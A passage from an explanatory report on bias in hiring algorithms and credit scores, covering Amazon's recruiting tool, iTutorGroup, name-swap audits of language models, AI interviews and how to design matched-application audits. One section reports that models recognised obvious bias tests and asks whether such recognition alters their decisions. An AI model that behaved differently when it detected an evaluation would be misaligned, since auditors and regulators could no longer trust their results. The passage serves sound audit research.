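| Qualification only | 0.65 | 0.65 | 300 men, 300 women | 1 |

Deleting the gender field changes the employer's results from those in the first row to those in the second. The 120 women who don't mention a women's college or club now get interviews, but the other 180 still don't, and the ratio is worse than the managers' 0.625. The gap closes only when the employer removes the proxy too.

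The cut-off matters as much as the data here. At 0.4, all three models would give every qualified applicant an interview. At 0.6, the first model would give women no chance of an interview, rather than just a lower one. An employer with room for only 300 interviews would get the same all-male list by picking the applicants with the highest scores.

Real CVs contain many weaker clues to gender, which are harder to remove. Imagine ten words that each appear independently in 60% of men's CVs and 30% of women's. Guessing "man" when a CV contains at least five of them, and "woman" otherwise, will be right about 84% of the time. With 20 such words, the best rule of this kind is right more than 90% of the time. A model can discriminate in this way without guessing anyone's gender, just by giving weight to words that were more common in the CVs of people managers hired.

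### Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool

Amazon ran into this problem with a tool it began building in 2014. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) cites five people familiar with the project, who said the team wanted software that could search the web for promising candidates and rate them from one to five stars. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them on CVs Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

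By 2015 Amazon had realised that its hiring tool was not treating women fairly for technical jobs. The tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the models to be neutral towards these terms, but could not be sure that they wouldn't use other proxies for gender. The models, which each recognised about 50,000 terms, gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

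A shortage of women in the data, which people often blame, need not produce this result by itself. If an employer hired 90 of 900 men and 10 of 100 women, a model that predicts hiring would learn a rate of 10% for both groups. But a model that scores CVs by their resemblance to those of past employees would favour men, because nine in ten of those employees are men. Goodman describes Amazon's failure as a search for resemblance in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*. Dastin does not say exactly what outcome Amazon's models predicted, so the case is better evidence of proxies than of label bias.

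The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and Dastin's sources said that Amazon shut the project down because the results were almost random. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Nobody has published how many women the tool ranked too low, or whether any of them lost a job because of it.

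### An age limit written into the software

iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China, is another well-known case, but its software did not need to learn anything from past decisions. According to the EEOC (2023), the company programmed it to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and it turned away more than 200 qualified applicants. One woman exposed the rule by accident or good instinct: after an instant rejection she applied again with a later birth date and got an interview, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* recounts.

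iTutorGroup denied the allegations but paid $365,000 to settle, HR Dive reported. The settlement barred the company from asking for a date of birth before making a job offer. That is a sensible remedy for a rule that uses date of birth directly, but it would do less against a learned preference for younger applicants, since a model could use graduation years instead. Better training data would not have helped iTutorGroup's applicants, because the alleged rule was written by hand. An investigator should therefore ask for the hand-written rules around a model before studying the model.

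### How much people discriminate

Whether a biased model makes hiring less fair depends on how fair the recruiters were before. In a classic study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with typically white names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts that gap at about 3.2 percentage points, on a callback rate of 6.5%.

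*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, by Kline, Rose and Walters, describes a much larger experiment run between 2019 and 2021. The researchers sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. The 2.1-point gap is not much smaller than the earlier one, but the contact rate for white names was only 9% higher, because these employers contacted a far larger share of applicants.

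The headline estimate from Kline and colleagues is a racial gap of 2.1 points, but Gao and colleagues later said the experiment found a gap of 1.6 points after accounting for employer and occupation. In the original paper, 1.6 is one estimate of how much the racial gap varies between companies. When Gao and colleagues ran a name-swap test on GPT-3.5, it favoured white names by 2.12 points, which is worse than a human baseline of 1.6 but about the same as one of 2.1.

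Discrimination also varied widely between employers. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Applicants over 40 had a disadvantage of 0.6 points.

Some of the companies may have used screening software, so this may not be a purely human baseline. But the gaps varied little between the outside firms that ran the companies' application websites, so Kline and colleagues think screening algorithms are unlikely to explain the differences between employers. Companies that handled contacts with applicants more centrally had much smaller racial gaps, which suggests that consistent procedures can help even without a model.

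### Algorithms that look for overlooked applicants

A model can do better than recruiters at predicting who will get hired and still reduce the number of Black and Hispanic applicants who get interviews. Li and colleagues found this when they tested screening models on past applications to a large US company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science.

The standard model picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of getting and accepting an offer. Such a model favours groups with a proven record, and if it rarely selects anyone else, it gets little data to show whether its predictions about them were wrong. The second model added a bonus for uncertainty, an approach computer scientists call exploration.

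Suppose the company has interviewed 200 people from college A and hired 60 of them (30%), but has interviewed only five from college B and hired one (20%). A standard model ranks A higher. An exploring model compares the highest plausible hiring rates, which by a rough 95% interval are 36% for A and 55% for B, so it selects more people from B for interviews. If the company hires three of the next 20 people it interviews from B, B's rate falls to 16% and its highest plausible rate to 30%, and the model goes back to A. If those interviews go well, the company has found good people it would otherwise have missed.

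The results below are per 1,000 interviews.

| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Interviewees eventually hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 94 | 100 |
| Standard model | 42 | 320 |
| Exploring model | 243 | 270 |

The exploring model gave up 50 of the standard model's hires, but it still did far better than the recruiters and selected more than twice as many Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews, without a quota. It also increased the share of Black, Hispanic and female interviewees when the researchers left race, ethnicity and gender out of its data.

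These hiring rates are estimates, because the researchers had outcomes only for people the company had interviewed. They inferred the rest from interviewed applicants with similar CVs. The estimates could be wrong if recruiters had noticed something important that the data left out. The researchers could check for this because the company assigned applications to screeners at random. Applicants chosen by strict screeners did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that the screeners had little useful information beyond the data.

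Label bias is harder to rule out, because the models learned from the company's own hiring decisions. The researchers had performance ratings and promotion data for a small number of employees, and their models' scores matched these better than the scores of a model that imitated recruiters. That is encouraging, but managers' ratings can be biased too.

### AI interviews

Software can also help by collecting new information about applicants who look weak on paper. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two, and human recruiters made every hiring decision. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

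AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more staying for at least 30 days, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that the people hired were no less productive. They think the AI did well because it was more consistent, so an applicant's chances depended less on which interviewer they got. This is strong evidence that AI interviews can help more applicants get jobs, but it doesn't show that the gaps between groups narrowed.

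*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested what an AI interview adds to a CV. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an AI interview. Some recruiters then saw the AI's report along with the CV, while others saw only the CV and an automated score based on it. A hiring manager interviewed everyone the recruiters shortlisted, without knowing which recruiters had seen the report. The manager passed 46% of the people chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it. Recruiters who had the report picked people with weaker CV scores but stronger skills in the interview, so the report probably helped some good applicants with unimpressive CVs.

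The size of the benefit is uncertain. The 17.5-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 34 points. A second experiment found a 20-point difference, but its interval runs from about −3 to 43, so the true effect could be zero. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1, which sells the interview software.

AI interviews can also discourage people from applying. In both experiments, about three-quarters of the people invited never completed the interview, which took 30 to 40 minutes. Gender, education, experience and CV quality together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out, but a figure that low is compatible with a large gap between groups. If 29% of men and 21% of women completed the interview, gender would explain only about 0.9% of the variation, even though women's completion rate would be about 72% of men's.

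In another experiment, Avery and colleagues randomly assigned about 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs to different procedures. According to Aka and colleagues, requiring a recorded, AI-evaluated interview cut the number who continued by about 53%, with the largest effect among women and the best-qualified applicants. An employer that introduces AI interviews should therefore count the applicants who drop out as well as those it rejects.

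### When many employers use similar models

An unfair employer does less damage if applicants can find a fairer one. Suppose ten employers each interview 20% of the same 1,000 applicants. If their choices are unrelated, about 107 people get no interview at all. If all ten use the same model and cut-off, 800 people get no interview, although the employers hold 2,000 interviews in both cases. Many employers do buy from the same suppliers. Workday, which faces a class action over alleged discrimination, sells screening software that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use, according to Gao and colleagues.

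In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) studied how often ten language models from different developers reject the same people. They gave each model a vacancy and two invented applicants, and asked it 20 times whom to interview. They then varied one applicant's apparent race, gender and age. They counted that applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other applicant more than half the time.

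Base models, which have learned only to predict text, excluded 5.6% of applicants in this sense. The figure rose to 17.3% after post-training, the further training that makes a model follow instructions and give useful answers. This figure is sometimes misread as the share of applicants that every model rejected. It would be about 1% if each model had firm preferences unrelated to the others', and about 50% if all ten always agreed, because one of the two applicants has to lose.

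Most of the increase came from models agreeing about skills and other qualifications, which is partly what an employer would want. Age accounted for much of the difference between groups. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. Post-training reduced older applicants' chances relative to younger ones by 3.6 percentage points on average, with reductions in eight of the ten models.

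It is less clear which part of post-training is responsible. Bone and colleagues could examine the stages separately in only one model, Olmo. Its penalty for older applicants grew from 5.1 to 10.1 points during supervised fine-tuning, when developers train a model on examples of good answers, and fell slightly in later stages. Supervised fine-tuning also brought the biggest improvement in how well the model matched applicants' qualifications to the job. The researchers caution against inferring too much from one model.

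The experiment also can't show how many people would fail to find work. All ten models judged the same applicant against the same rival for the same vacancy, but a real jobseeker faces different rivals for each job and may be hired elsewhere. The level of exclusion also depends heavily on the question. When the researchers asked the models to score applicants from 1 to 10 instead of choosing between two, the post-trained models excluded roughly half of applicants in every group, although older applicants still did worse.

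An employer that tests only its own tool can't detect this kind of exclusion. Bone and colleagues want regulators to run standard tests on many employers' tools and measure how closely the tools' biases match. These tests should include different vacancies and rivals, and count how many applicants get no interview anywhere.

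## How to audit a hiring tool with matched applications

A matched-application audit submits applications that are identical except for one signal, such as the applicant's name, and compares the decisions. Economists developed the method to test human recruiters. It works even better on software, because an auditor can run tens of thousands of applications through a language model, enough to reveal very small differences in the decisions.

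### How to build the pairs

Gao and colleagues used the method on fourteen language models. They built four pairs of applicant profiles for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs at large US companies. The profiles in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, and differed only in name. One name was distinctively Black (Black-coded) and the other distinctively white (White-coded).

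The researchers gave every model the same instructions, which were to act as a hiring manager, read one advertisement and one profile, and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero. Someone auditing a real tool should use the employer's instructions and settings, and record the exact version of the model in case the supplier replaces it. They should also use real advertisements, because *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the wording may affect which gender a model favours.

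Before running anything, the auditor should decide which comparison is the main one and how many pairs it needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% significance level, the number of pairs is roughly

7.85 × (share of pairs that get different decisions) / gap²

If 6% of pairs get different decisions, it takes about 1,200 pairs to detect a gap of two percentage points and about 19,000 to detect a gap of half a percentage point. A small pilot will give a rough idea of what share of pairs get different decisions.

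### Count the pairs that got different decisions

If names made no difference, a pair with two different decisions would be equally likely to favour either name, like a coin toss. GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the audit, gave different decisions in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, so about 698 should have favoured each name. In fact 953 favoured the White-coded name and 443 the Black-coded one. McNemar's test measures how far such a split is from even:

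(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. The other 22,628 pairs, in which both applicants got the same decision, don't affect this statistic, but they do affect the size of the gap, which is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but four pairs shared each advertisement. Gao and colleagues therefore also resampled whole advertisements, which gave a 95% confidence interval from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

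A statistic of 186 is strong evidence that the gap is real, but not that it is large. GPT-3.5 accepted 91% of applicants, so the selection-rate ratio is about 0.98, far above the 0.8 warning level. The gap looks worse in the rejection rates, because the model rejected Black-coded names about a quarter more often than White-coded ones.

### Newer models reversed the gap

Of the thirteen models released from 2024 on, nine significantly favoured Black-coded names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. With fourteen models, a few gaps could look significant by chance, but seven of the nine remain significant after a correction for this. The table gives some examples, with McNemar statistics calculated from the published counts.

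| Model | Released | Only White-coded name advanced | Only Black-coded name advanced | Gap in points | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | 2.12 for White-coded | 186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01 for Black-coded | 143 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 381 | 527 | 0.61 for Black-coded | 23 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 0.16, not significant | 0.5 |
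| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | 0.14, not significant | 0.6 |

The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the twelve newer models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two showed no significant gap. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap. It advanced about 28% of women and 22% of men, a ratio of 0.79, which was the only ratio below 0.8 in the audit.

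Gao and colleagues think developers' attempts to align their models overcorrected the earlier bias and have since become more balanced. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found that models slightly favoured women and non-white applicants, and they too suspect post-training is the cause. This explanation is plausible, but only one of the fourteen models, GPT-3.5, dates from 2023, so the evidence for a change between generations depends heavily on it. Factors other than a model's age also matter. Meta released Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Llama-3.3-70B only four months apart, and the larger one showed no significant racial gap.

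### A gap of zero can hide arbitrary decisions

GPT-oss-120b gave different decisions in 2,803 pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5, but it favored the White-coded applicant in about half of them and the Black-coded applicant in the rest. The model advanced only 13% of applicants, so nearly half of the White-coded applicants it advanced had an otherwise identical Black-coded counterpart whom it rejected, and vice versa. A report that gave only the gap between the groups would miss these inconsistent decisions and make the model look excellent.

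Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found a similar problem in AI-written summaries of CVs. They had four models write nearly a million summaries, changing only the applicant's name. Each summary had three sentences covering the facts and a fourth assessing how well the applicant suited the job. The facts hardly changed with the name, but the assessment sometimes did. In summaries of one application for a chief executive's job, the phrase "the ability to direct staff" appeared under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's.

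Two of the four models then scored the applicants out of ten. Changing the name moved an applicant across a cut-off of 6 in about 9% to 10% of comparisons when the models were given only the summary's fourth sentence, which contains the verdict, compared with 3% to 6% when they were given the CV itself. No group consistently gained or lost much. The rate was 4.4% with the full summary, so the risk is greatest when a recruiter reads only the verdict.

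Much of this instability had little to do with names. Between 72% and 88% of the cases with unusually large changes in wording also changed a lot when the researchers kept the name and altered only the random seed, a number that determines the software's random choices. An auditor should therefore submit some identical applications twice. If 5% of them get a different decision the second time, and 6% get a different decision when the name changes, the 6% is mostly noise. This check also identifies applicants who need a human reviewer because their decision changes on resubmission, and it doesn't require recording anyone's race.

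### Why other audits disagree

The best-known evidence that language models prefer white applicants comes from Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, and selected the 10% of CVs whose numbers were closest to those of a job description. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of tests, and Black names in 8.6%. (Each test covered one model and one occupation, so 85.1% isn't the share of applicants who lost out.)

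However, the white names in these tests were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, roughly matching the relative sizes of the two populations. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally common names, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The models may therefore have been reacting partly to how common a name was. The original result would still matter, because a preference for common names will harm Black applicants if they tend to have rarer names. An audit should test both equally common names and names whose frequencies reflect the sizes of the populations.

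Audits of GPT-3.5 have reached opposite conclusions about gender. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had the model score about 361,000 fictitious CVs on a 100-point scale. Women scored 0.45 points higher than men with similar qualifications, whereas Gao and colleagues found that the model favoured men. Part of the reason may be that the audits tested different decisions. When a model accepts 91% of applicants, the audit tests which of the weakest it rejects. An and colleagues considered an employer hiring everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants.

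An auditor should also compare combinations of race and gender, because opposite differences among men and women can cancel out in an average by race. Black applicants scored only 0.07 points lower than white applicants on average, because Black men scored 0.30 points lower than white men while Black women scored 0.16 points higher than white women. These differences are small on a 100-point scale, but the model usually gave scores in multiples of five, so an average loss of 0.3 points could mean that 6% of Black men lost five points each. At the cut-off of 80, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than white men.

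VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), by the same researchers, reports that four newer models also favoured women, and that most of the five models gave Black men lower scores than white men. Gao and colleagues published racial gaps for men and women combined, so their results don't rule out a penalty for Black men.

An employer that uses a model both to select candidates and to set pay has to audit both decisions, because the model can favour women in one and men in the other. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven older models and found that they were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV, but all except GPT-4 and Gemini tended to offer women less pay. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five models estimated salaries about 1% to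 3% higher for men, whether the researchers told them to act as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. One of the five, GPT-4o-mini, favoured women by 1.85 points when Gao and colleagues asked it about phone interviews.

Keita and colleagues changed the wording used to describe applicants as well as the name, title and pronouns. Their male applicants might be a "technical lead" and their female ones a "people manager", because people often describe men and women in such different terms. In a follow-up with 300 CVs, the researchers separated the effect of this wording from that of the name, title and pronouns. Where those three had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. The wording accounted for the rest, and an employer might reasonably consider some of that wording relevant to the job.

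The choice of cue can change the result. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed both the size and the direction of the measured bias. A CV without a name isn't a neutral baseline either. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes one model that scored an underqualified applicant lower with a name, whether male or female, than without one.

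Short, artificial prompts may also understate the problem. Keita and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks (2025) in which adding realistic details about the hiring process produced gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates, favouring Black and female applicants. Simple instructions to avoid bias did not prevent these gaps.

The most consistent finding about chat models is that those from 2024 and 2025 tend to favour women when choosing which applicants to advance. The evidence on race is more mixed, and some of the newest models show no clear gap by gender or race.

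### When the test creates or hides the gap

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the question's format could explain such disagreements. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five current models to see whether the same happened with job applications, loans and medical triage (deciding which patients need urgent care).

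The researchers planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups, three kinds of decision and three formats: a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no answer and a ranking of four applicants. At the usual 5% level, about two of the 36 would look significant even if no real gaps existed. After the researchers corrected for this, none of the comparisons was significant. In hiring, the models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than white applicants on the five-point scale, about half the advantage in the charity study. The gap in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 percentage points in favour of white applicants, with a confidence interval that included zero.

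Side-by-side tests of identical applications are uninformative if the instructions allow ties. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models one application under four names, the models ranked all four equal every time. They also ranked every set equal when the applicants differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that the models had recognised a test of racial bias and were hiding a preference.

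The models usually recognised these obvious tests. When the researchers showed a model its earlier request and asked what the request was for, the model described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the question was multiple choice and included a fairness test as an option, models chose that option 100% of the time. But the list seems to have suggested the answer, because models also chose that option for 74% of control requests that contained no racial contrast.

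It is unclear whether recognising a test changes a model's decisions. In this experiment, the sets that models recognised were also the sets with identical applications, so the researchers couldn't separate the two effects. Applications shown one at a time, as in the audit by Gao and colleagues, are much harder to recognise as tests. The models never described them as bias tests when they weren't given a list of options.

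Forbidding ties creates the opposite problem, because a forced choice can turn a trivial preference into a win. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested nine models on pairs of CVs that suggested different ethnic backgrounds. When the models had to choose a winner, the selection-rate ratio was 0.39, which would normally be alarming. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of pairs as ties, and the gap disappeared. But if the employer's tool has to put equal applicants in order, its way of breaking ties affects real people, so the auditor should also test it with ties forbidden.

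The order in which applicants are listed can affect their ranking as much as their race or gender. In the rankings that Vohra and Ravikiran studied, being listed first improved an applicant's position by 0.11 places on average. That was about twice the largest effect of race or gender, although the difference was not statistically significant. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found an advantage for applicants listed last. Four models compared pairs of CVs in which one was clearly stronger, and two of the models picked the stronger CV less than half the time when it came first.

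An auditor can remove this effect from the results by testing every order, which means two orders for a pair and 24 for a set of four. The employer still has to deal with it when using the tool. If the tool reads applicants in alphabetical order, a preference for the first applicant listed could favour ethnic groups whose surnames tend to come early in the alphabet.

### How to make the result trustworthy

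An auditor should start with the format the employer uses, then try at least one other. If a tool scores applicants from 0 to 100 and a recruiter interviews everyone above 70, the audit should report the gaps in both scores and interviews. A gap that appears in only one format may still be real, but the auditor shouldn't describe it as a general property of the model.

Auditors should disguise tests of rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran put four applications of different quality in each request and rotated the names, so that over many rankings each race appeared equally often at each quality level and list position. No request contained identical applications, and when asked an open question, the models described only 2% of these requests as bias tests. This method needs many more requests, because the quality of the applications causes most of the variation in the rankings.

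The rotation has to be exact. When the same researchers tried different wordings of their instructions, one version seemed to produce a penalty of 0.32 points for Black applicants. They then found that a scheduling mistake had given the Black names weaker applications on average. When they compared the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01. They would have caught the mistake if they had averaged the scores that each group's applications received in an earlier, balanced test and checked that the averages matched.

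An audit that finds nothing needs evidence that it could have found something. One way to get it is to plant a disparity of known size in the data and see whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their triage rankings:

| Planted disparity | Estimated disparity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
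| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detected the two larger disparities but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. Planting disparities this way tests the statistics but not the requests sent to the model. To test the whole process, an auditor could instruct a copy of the tool to mark down one group, then have a colleague audit both the copy and the original without knowing which is which.

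The report should also state the smallest gap that the audit had an 80% chance of detecting, because "no bias found" doesn't tell readers how large a gap the audit could have missed. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, Vohra and Ravikiran could detect a gap of about half a percentage point. Their hiring rankings were much less sensitive at first, with a smallest detectable gap of 0.25 places, so they collected five times as many rankings and lowered it to 0.07. They could then rule out a penalty for Black applicants of more than about 0.05 places. They could not rule out similar penalties in lending or triage, where they had no extra data.

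### What matched applications leave out

Most of these audits tested a language model with a short prompt. A real hiring tool may also extract information from CVs, apply the employer's rules, and pass a summary to a recruiter, and each step can add or remove bias. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, tested something closer to a full ranking system. But it used a representative system and example data with 100 invented base candidates, so the results don't show how fair any employer's tool is.

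Yashwant and colleagues included signals of age, disability, language and place of residence, which other audits tend to neglect. Changes in scores and shortlists stayed within the audit's limits, but some results for how much the ranking moved were borderline. One of these came from the neutral applications, which had no added signal. This is another reason to measure ordinary noise before attributing a change to a group difference.

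Other studies suggest that the neglected signals deserve more attention than names. Keita and colleagues cite experiments in which GPT-4 ranked a CV lower if it mentioned disability-related awards, and models suggested less prestigious jobs to people who wrote in African American English. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) found less bias by race and gender in recent models, but significant bias by educational background. Age is another obvious gap, since older applicants did worst when Bone and colleagues tested which applicants many models reject.

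These tests are still necessary when names are deleted from CVs. Chen and Xiao removed the names, gave every applicant the same language skills, and left clues to ethnic background only in a section about activities and interests. The models still identified the intended background 76% of the time. With the faintest clues, success ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model. Scores did not differ noticeably as a result, and any common ethnic effect was below 0.13 points out of 100. So a model's ability to infer someone's background isn't proof that it discriminates, but it means an employer can't rely on deleting names as a safeguard.

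Matched applications also can't detect a rule that disadvantages a group through its qualifications or work history. Suppose a tool rejects everyone who has been out of work for a year, including 30% of female applicants and 10% of male ones. Both members of every matched pair would get the same decision, because their work histories are identical. But the tool would advance 70% of women and 90% of men, a ratio of 0.78. To find such a rule, the employer has to compare selection rates among its real applicants, and then ask whether the rule is necessary.

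Equal treatment also doesn't show that a tool can identify qualified applicants. A tool that advances everyone would pass, and most of the models that Chen and Xiao tested shortlisted every applicant. Auditors can make the test harder by adding pairs that differ in a real qualification. Roy and colleagues did this by removing three required qualifications from each CV. When they prompted the models to check for each qualification, one model detected only 26% of the missing ones, while the best detected 87%. For a software engineering job, the average score given by the weakest model fell from 72 to 59.5 after the removals, but the model still shortlisted the applicant every time.

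A model that passes this harder test can compare a CV with a list of requirements. The test doesn't show whether those requirements predict who will do the job well. The employer can find that out only by following up the people it hires and testing some of those it would have rejected.

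## How to test whether a credit score penalises poverty or measures risk

Researchers can check credit scores against later behaviour much more thoroughly than they can check hiring tools. Credit bureaus, the companies that collect lenders' records, can follow most people's debts for years, even after a lender has turned them down. An employer, by contrast, rarely finds out how well a rejected applicant would have worked.

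Poorer people miss more payments, so even an accurate score will be lower for them on average. The score penalises poverty if it overstates their risk or does not distinguish the reliable borrowers among them from the rest, and each of these failings needs its own test.

### From a credit file to points

US credit scores usually predict whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on any debt within two years. The exact formulas are secret, but *Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024) lists the weights that the industry publishes for the contents of a credit file: 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for length of credit history, and 10% each for new credit and the mix of credit types.

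A traditional scorecard starts from the odds of repayment. If 30 people repay for each one who defaults, the odds are 30 to 1. A statistical model estimates the natural logarithm of the odds by adding up one term for each fact in the file. The developer then converts the total into points by choosing a score for some reference odds and a number of points that doubles the odds. If odds of 30 to 1 earn 600 points and 20 points double the odds, the formula is

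score = 600 + (20/ln 2) × ln(odds/30)

For odds of 15 to 1, ln(15/30) is −ln 2, so the score is 600 − 20 = 580.

| Score | Odds of repayment | Chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| 620 | 60 to 1 | 1.6% |
| 600 | 30 to 1 | 3.2% |
| 580 | 15 to 1 | 6.3% |
| 540 | 3.75 to 1 | 21% |

Because the score is a sum of separate terms, any fact that halves the odds of repayment lowers it by 20 points, whatever else is in the file. Three such facts lower a score from 600 to 540 and raise the chance of default from about 3% to 21%.

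Income isn't an input to the credit score. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) attributes its absence to regulatory restrictions. Lenders typically consider income separately, by comparing an applicant's debts and earnings. But low income can still lower a score indirectly.

### People without scores

Some people have no credit file, and others have one with too little recent information to produce a score. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025) estimates that 13.5 million US adults had no credit record in 2010. In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, had put the 2010 number at 25.9 million. People still quote that figure, but it was too high because the data left out records that contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts.

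| Share of US adults | 2010, original | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| A record but no score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| A score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

The correction mostly moved people from the first row to the second, where they still had no score. In 2020 about 7 million adults had no record and another 25 million had a record but no score. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) uses the same two figures and reports a further 63 million people with subprime scores, the lowest band.

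Missing files don't explain much of the gap between rich and poor, though. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. They found that 91% had a credit file by the age of 30, and that the share hardly varied with parental income. (Their estimate of people without files is higher than the CFPB's, probably because some credit files belong to people who have left the country.)

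### Where low income costs points

A thin file, with few accounts or only a few years of history, lowers a person's score even if they have never missed a payment. Someone who avoids debt until age 35 has a short history and a poor mix of credit.

Small credit limits have a similar effect. A $400 balance uses 80% of a $500 limit but only 4% of a $10,000 limit, and scores usually treat high use of a limit as a sign of risk. People with low scores tend to get low limits, which makes it harder to improve their scores. Blattner and Nelson describe a similar cycle, in which unequal access to credit today produces unequal credit files later.

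Savings also protect a score. Suppose two people each face a $600 car repair. One pays from savings. The other misses a $35 card payment because of the repair, and the late fee pushes the card balance closer to its limit. The credit file shows the missed payment but not the repair. If the payment stays overdue for 90 days, it becomes the event that the score is meant to predict.

Many of these missed payments aren't on loans. The Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?* reports that young adults' repayment records typically first diverge over phone or utility bills that companies send to debt collectors. Bakker and colleagues found that by age 30, 62% of people whose parents were in the bottom fifth by income had recently been at least 90 days late on a payment, compared with 20% of those whose parents were in the top fifth.

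Rent can lower a tenant's score without ever raising it. Landlords often don't report rent paid on time, but they may send unpaid rent to a collector, who can report it. A tenant who pays $1,200 a month on time for ten years may have no record of those payments in their credit file, while a homeowner with a similar mortgage has a ten-year record.

Medical debt is the most disputed item, since people seldom choose to take it on. In January 2025 the CFPB issued a rule to remove medical bills from credit reports and stop lenders from using them. The rule would have removed an estimated $49 billion of debt (Public Citizen, *Texas court ends federal medical-debt credit reporting rule*) from the reports of about 15 million people (CBS News, *Federal judge reverses a CFPB rule to strip medical debt from credit*). Industry groups sued, and after the change of administration the CFPB joined them in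 asking the court to cancel the rule. A federal judge in Texas did so on 11 July 2025.

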